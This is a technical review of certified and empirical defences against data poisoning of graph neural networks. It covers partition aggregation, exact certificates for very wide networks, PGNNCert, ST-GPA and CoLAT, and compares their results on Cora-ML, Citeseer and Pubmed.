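*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. A hash function, which turns any piece of data into a number that looks random, assigns each example to a part. The assignment must depend only on the example, because if examples were assigned in turn, inserting one at the beginning would move all the others to different parts. Training must also be deterministic, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model.

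Adding or deleting an example then affects one model, which can at most move one vote from the winning class to a rival. Each change therefore cuts the lead by no more than two votes, and the prediction withstands at least

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_{\text{winner}} - n_{\text{rival}} - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where $t$ is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are 80 models, of which 52 vote for the winner, 20 for the closest rival and 8 for other classes. Sixteen changes can reduce this to 36 against 36. If ties go to the original winner, the prediction withstands 16 changes. If they go to the rival, it withstands 15.

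Unlike randomized smoothing, this calculation involves no sampling, so the guarantee is certain. In a vote over random subgraphs, a planted example can enter several training sets, but here it can't.

With $k$ parts, no prediction can withstand more than $k/2$ changes, so a strong certificate needs many parts. But each model then has less data. Levine and Feizi's results for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, show how much this costs:

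| Attack | Parts | Accuracy without attack (%) | Changes at which certified accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or deleting images | 50 | 70.2 | 9 |
| | 250 | 55.7 | 5 |
| | 1,000 | 44.5 | – |
| Changing labels | 50 | 90.9 | 25 |
| | 250 | 90.3 | 124 |
| | 1,000 | 89.0 | 392 |

Label changes are easier to withstand because the images stay clean. Every model can first learn from all 50,000 images without their labels, and only the labels have to be split. This version also assigns images to parts by their position in a sorted list that ignores the labels, instead of by a hash, so a false label affects one part. In the general version, a false label counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, which may fall in different parts.

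*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate predictions require $n$ clean examples, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. If this is right, partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn from as few examples as possible.

### Solving for the worst case in very wide networks

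Partition aggregation makes no assumptions about how the models learn. The alternative is to calculate what training would do. As the layers of a network get wider, its training becomes simpler. In the limit of infinite width it depends only on a fixed table of numbers, the neural tangent kernel, whose entry $Q_{ti}$ measures how strongly training on node $i$ changes the output for node $t$. With a suitable loss function, the trained network then makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the prediction for a target $t$ is the sign of

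$$p_t = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C$$

where $y_i$ are the training labels, $\alpha_i$ are weights that training gives to the $m$ labelled nodes, and $C$ is a fixed limit. Suppose three labelled nodes have kernel entries of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, labels of +1, +1 and −1, and weights of 1. The sum is 1.1, so the target belongs to class +1. Flipping the first label gives −0.7 and changes the prediction.

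In general, a flip also changes the weights, which is why poisoning is a two-level problem. The best weights solve a convex problem, so a set of equations and inequalities identifies them exactly. Sabanayagam and colleagues replaced the inner level with these conditions and rewrote the remaining products as linear constraints with binary variables. Standard software can then search for the worst set of label flips. If $p_t$ keeps its sign under those flips, the prediction is safe. Otherwise, the flips are a successful attack.

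Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, use the same approach for small changes to node features. Such changes alter the kernel, so they calculate the lowest and highest value of each entry and let the attacker choose any value in between. Some combinations of values don't correspond to any real features, so the method can fail to certify a prediction that is robust. To cover backdoors, where the attacker also alters the target's features after training, they widen the ranges for the target's kernel entries. Their certificate can cover small changes to every labelled node, which a vote over parts can't do because such an attack would affect every model. The certified accuracy was close to the accuracy under an actual attack when the changes were small, but the gap widened for larger changes.

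To test certificates against false labels, Sabanayagam and colleagues used the two largest classes of Cora-ML with 20 labelled papers, so a 5% budget allows one flipped label. With one flip, certified accuracy was 79.1% for APPNP, which spreads class scores by PageRank; 52.8% for GraphSAGE, which adds up the neighbours' features; and 22.7% for a network that ignores links. With four flips, they could not certify any prediction individually.

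They also calculated how many predictions a single attack on the whole test set could change. For a GCN, at least 86.4% of the predictions stayed the same after one flip, 55.6% after two and 46.8% after three. The share hardly fell with four or five flips, and they could not explain why. One possible reason is that, with only two classes, an attack that pushes every node into one class leaves the nodes already in that class unchanged.

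The method needs three binary variables per label, and the computing time can grow exponentially with their number. According to Gosch, Chen and colleagues, it can handle at most 100 to 200 labels. They mention a 2026 extension by Mohgaonkar and colleagues that can handle image datasets but loses some accuracy. The guarantees also hold only for infinitely wide networks, or with high probability for very wide ones, but the GCNs that Gosch, Chen and colleagues trained for their tests have eight units in the hidden layer.

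### Too few labels and links to split

Partition aggregation has no such limit on size, but Gosch, Chen and colleagues found that graphs contain too little data to divide. In their version of Cora-ML, 843 of the 2,810 papers have training labels. Splitting these labels into 80 parts gives each model about ten labels for seven classes. The models' vote is right for only about 40% of the papers, compared with 78.8% for a single GCN trained on all the labels. With 100 parts, accuracy falls to just over 20%.

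Splitting the 7,981 links into 50 parts similarly leaves each model with only about 160, so at least 88% of the papers have no links in that model's part. A GCN without links is an ordinary neural network that classifies each paper by its words.

As with evasion, such a network sets the minimum for any certificate against changed links: if the certified accuracy is lower, the owner would do better to discard the graph. This test is demanding, since the links often add only a few points of accuracy:

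| Accuracy without attack (%) | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores links | 74.0 | 70.4 | 67.8 | 73.1 |
| GCN | 78.8 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 83.7 |
| APPNP | 85.1 | 72.3 | 83.4 | 87.5 |

On Citeseer, the GCN doesn't clear the bar even without an attack. The bar for Pubmed may be too low, because a model that Jin and colleagues trained without links reached 84.1% there, though they used a different selection of training papers.

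### A certificate that fails the test

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* introduced PGNNCert, which splits links into parts by hashing the IDs of their two end nodes. In a second version, every link becomes two one-way links, and all links leading out of a node go to the same part, so a fake node affects only one model, no matter how many links it has.

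On Cora-ML, PGNNCert lowered a GCN's accuracy from 73% to 68%. With 60 parts, its certified accuracy for 25 changes was 58.8%, well below the 74.0% of the network that ignores links. These figures come from different selections of papers, so Gosch, Chen and colleagues reran PGNNCert's published code and compared both models on the same papers. PGNNCert scored below the network that ignores links on every dataset. For Pubmed, this result depends on the rerun, since PGNNCert's published accuracy of 83% to 85% is above the 73.1% in the table.

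The same test applies to the guarantee for fake nodes. A network trained only on the words of labelled papers is also immune to any number of unlabelled fake papers. Gosch, Chen and colleagues also object to the guarantee for altered features. Every part contains all the nodes, so a labelled node with false features enters the training of every model. They consider this guarantee valid only for classifying whole graphs.

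In classifying whole graphs, PGNNCert beat an older voting method but was at best little better than guessing. On two sets of protein graphs, each with two classes, its certified accuracy was 51.8% and 57.8% for five changed links, and 26.0% and 33.0% for ten. A classifier that always predicted the more common class would be right for at least half of the graphs under any attack.

PGNNCert also kept 66.1% accuracy on Cora-ML when Metattack made 40 changes, equal to about 0.5% of the links. In Metattack's original tests, twice as many changes had barely affected an undefended GCN.

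### Filling the gaps with invented labels and links

Gosch, Chen and colleagues' own method, ST-GPA, splits the data and then adds artificial data to each part. It hashes features instead of node numbers. If $\mathbf{x}_i$ stands for the features of node $i$ and $\Vert$ joins two lists of features, the parts for a link and for a label are

$$\text{part}(i,j) = \big[h(\mathbf{x}_i\Vert\mathbf{x}_j)+h(\mathbf{x}_j\Vert\mathbf{x}_i)\big] \bmod k, \qquad \text{part}(y_i) = h(\mathbf{x}_i) \bmod k$$

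Adding up both node orders gives the same part whichever node comes first. Each added link, deleted link or false label affects one model. Moving one end of a link counts as two changes.

If the attacker can change only labels, every model can use the whole graph. ST-GPA spreads the few labels in each part along the links and gives artificial labels to the 50 highest-scoring nodes per class. It then trains a graph neural network on the enlarged set and adds that network's 50 most confident predictions per class. This order usually works best, because a network learns little from ten labels, whereas spreading labels requires no training. ST-GPA creates these artificial labels separately for each part, so a false label in one part can't affect the others.

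If the attacker can change only links, every model can use all the labels. ST-GPA trains a network on the few links in each part, then adds links between nodes that the network confidently assigns to the same class. ST-GPA can add up to 20 times as many links as the original graph had.

Without an attack, the vote was around 80% accurate with split labels and 76% with split links. In both cases, its certified accuracy was much higher than that of plain partition aggregation. Up to a certain number of changed links, its certified accuracy was also higher than the accuracy of the network that ignores links. With 80 parts, the label certificate for Cora-ML covers at most 40 false labels, or 4.7% of the total. With 800 parts, the link certificate covers at most 400 changes, about Metattack's usual budget of 5% of the links. A prediction reaches these limits only if all the models agree.

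The results for links may be weak evidence of the original graph's value. Splitting Cora-ML into 800 parts leaves each model with about ten genuine links and up to 160,000 invented ones. Most of the gain over the network without links therefore probably comes from the features, the labels and the invented links. A single model with invented links but no genuine ones would be immune to any number of link changes, which would make it a stricter comparison than the plain network Gosch, Chen and colleagues used.

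For an attacker who can change both labels and links, ST-GPA splits both into parts and certifies a combined budget. A margin of ten changes covers, for example, four false labels and six altered links. ST-GPA generates links before labels, because spreading labels requires a meaningful graph. Without an attack, the vote's accuracy was about 67%. The smaller networks had enough data for only about ten parts, and the joint certificate barely covered one change. Pubmed's 5,915 training labels allowed 200 or more parts.

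ST-GPA can also be compared with the exact method for wide networks, on the two-class version of Cora-ML:

| Certified accuracy (%) | 5% of labels flipped | 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| ST-GPA | 66.5 ± 17.8 | 36.2 ± 1.4 |
| Exact method for wide networks | 68.7 ± 6.8 | 32.6 ± 2.0 |

The difference at 5% is far smaller than the variation between runs. At 10%, both methods score below one half, and a model that always predicts the larger class would reach one half whatever the labels were.

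Gosch, Chen and colleagues also attacked ST-GPA's vote with links chosen to harm a single GCN, and the vote's accuracy hardly changed. They point out that the attack was not adaptive. To design an adaptive attack, someone would have to trace each link's effect through the partition and the training of hundreds of models, which nobody has done.

The invented labels and links both rely on homophily. On artificial graphs, the method began to help when 60% of links joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. The share is 81% in Cora, but in many heterophilic networks it is far below the level the method needs.

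Computing time is a problem mainly when links are split. On one graphics processor, training on one part with split labels took about 6 seconds for Cora-ML and 41 seconds for the much larger ogbn-arxiv. With split links, training on one part of ogbn-arxiv took 68 seconds, even when ST-GPA generated only as many links as the original graph had. At that rate, 800 parts would take 15 hours, and larger graphs usually need more generated links than this.

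The certificates also assume that all features are clean. Every model uses the features of all nodes, so changing one paper's features could influence every vote. The hash also depends on the features, so the change could move the paper's labels and links to other parts.

### Training against false labels

Attacks on labels often change 10% to 30% of them, far more than the certificates for Cora-ML cover. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) presents CoLAT, an empirical defence against attacks of this size, without a proven guarantee. CoLAT trains a classifier while repeatedly changing the labels that look most suspicious.

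To find suspicious labels, CoLAT trains a second network that gives each node a vector $\mathbf{z}$ of length 1. Each link between nodes $i$ and $j$ adds the following to that network's loss:

$$\ell_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1-\mathbf{z}_i^{\top}\mathbf{z}_j & \text{if the labels agree}\\ \max(0,\ \mathbf{z}_i^{\top}\mathbf{z}_j-\gamma) & \text{if they differ}\end{cases}$$

A node's score is the average over its links. If the margin γ is 0.5 and a paper's vector has a similarity of 0.9 to those of its neighbours, the score is 0.1 when all the labels agree and 0.4 when an attacker has given the paper a different label. CoLAT takes the nodes with the highest scores, gives each the label that most increases the classifier's current error, trains the classifier on the result and repeats the process.

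The table compares CoLAT with an undefended GCN and with PIGNN, a defence against random label errors. NTK and SMulti are published attacks that use a simplified model of training to select their changes.

| Accuracy (%) | No attack | NTK, 10% of labels | NTK, 30% | SMulti, 10% | SMulti, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cora-ML* | | | | | |
| Undefended GCN | 82.7 | 64.7 | 46.3 | 66.7 | 35.6 |
| PIGNN | 82.4 | 67.3 | 45.8 | 74.5 | 48.9 |
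| CoLAT | 83.8 | 77.7 | 53.4 | 78.8 | 67.4 |
| *Citeseer* | | | | | |
| Undefended GCN | 74.1 | 67.2 | 33.2 | 67.4 | 41.0 |
| PIGNN | 69.2 | 68.9 | 35.7 | 71.3 | 47.3 |
| CoLAT | 74.2 | 72.9 | 42.9 | 71.4 | 59.4 |
| *Pubmed* | | | | | |
| Undefended GCN | 79.4 | 69.4 | 35.2 | 74.3 | 49.9 |
| PIGNN | 81.0 | 72.0 | 45.7 | 79.8 | 46.6 |
| CoLAT | 81.7 | 77.1 | 76.4 | 78.4 | 71.1 |

CoLAT seems to work more through repeated training on changing labels than through correcting them. In one run on Cora-ML, SMulti had falsified 28 labels. CoLAT restored 10 of them, gave 7 another wrong label and made 13 correct labels wrong. The number of wrong labels rose from 28 to 31, yet accuracy improved by 12 percentage points. When Bissessur and colleagues used the second network only once, to correct labels before training, accuracy under SMulti with 20% false labels rose by about 8 points, compared with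 26 for the full method.

The gains were smaller on the heterophilic network Actor, where a label that differs from the neighbours' is a much weaker sign of an attack. Under SMulti with 10% false labels, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 24.4%, but CoLAT did slightly worse than an undefended GCN under NTK. Bissessur and colleagues tested published attacks, none of which was designed to counter CoLAT. An attacker who knew about it could give a group of linked papers the same false label, so that each paper's label matched its neighbours'.
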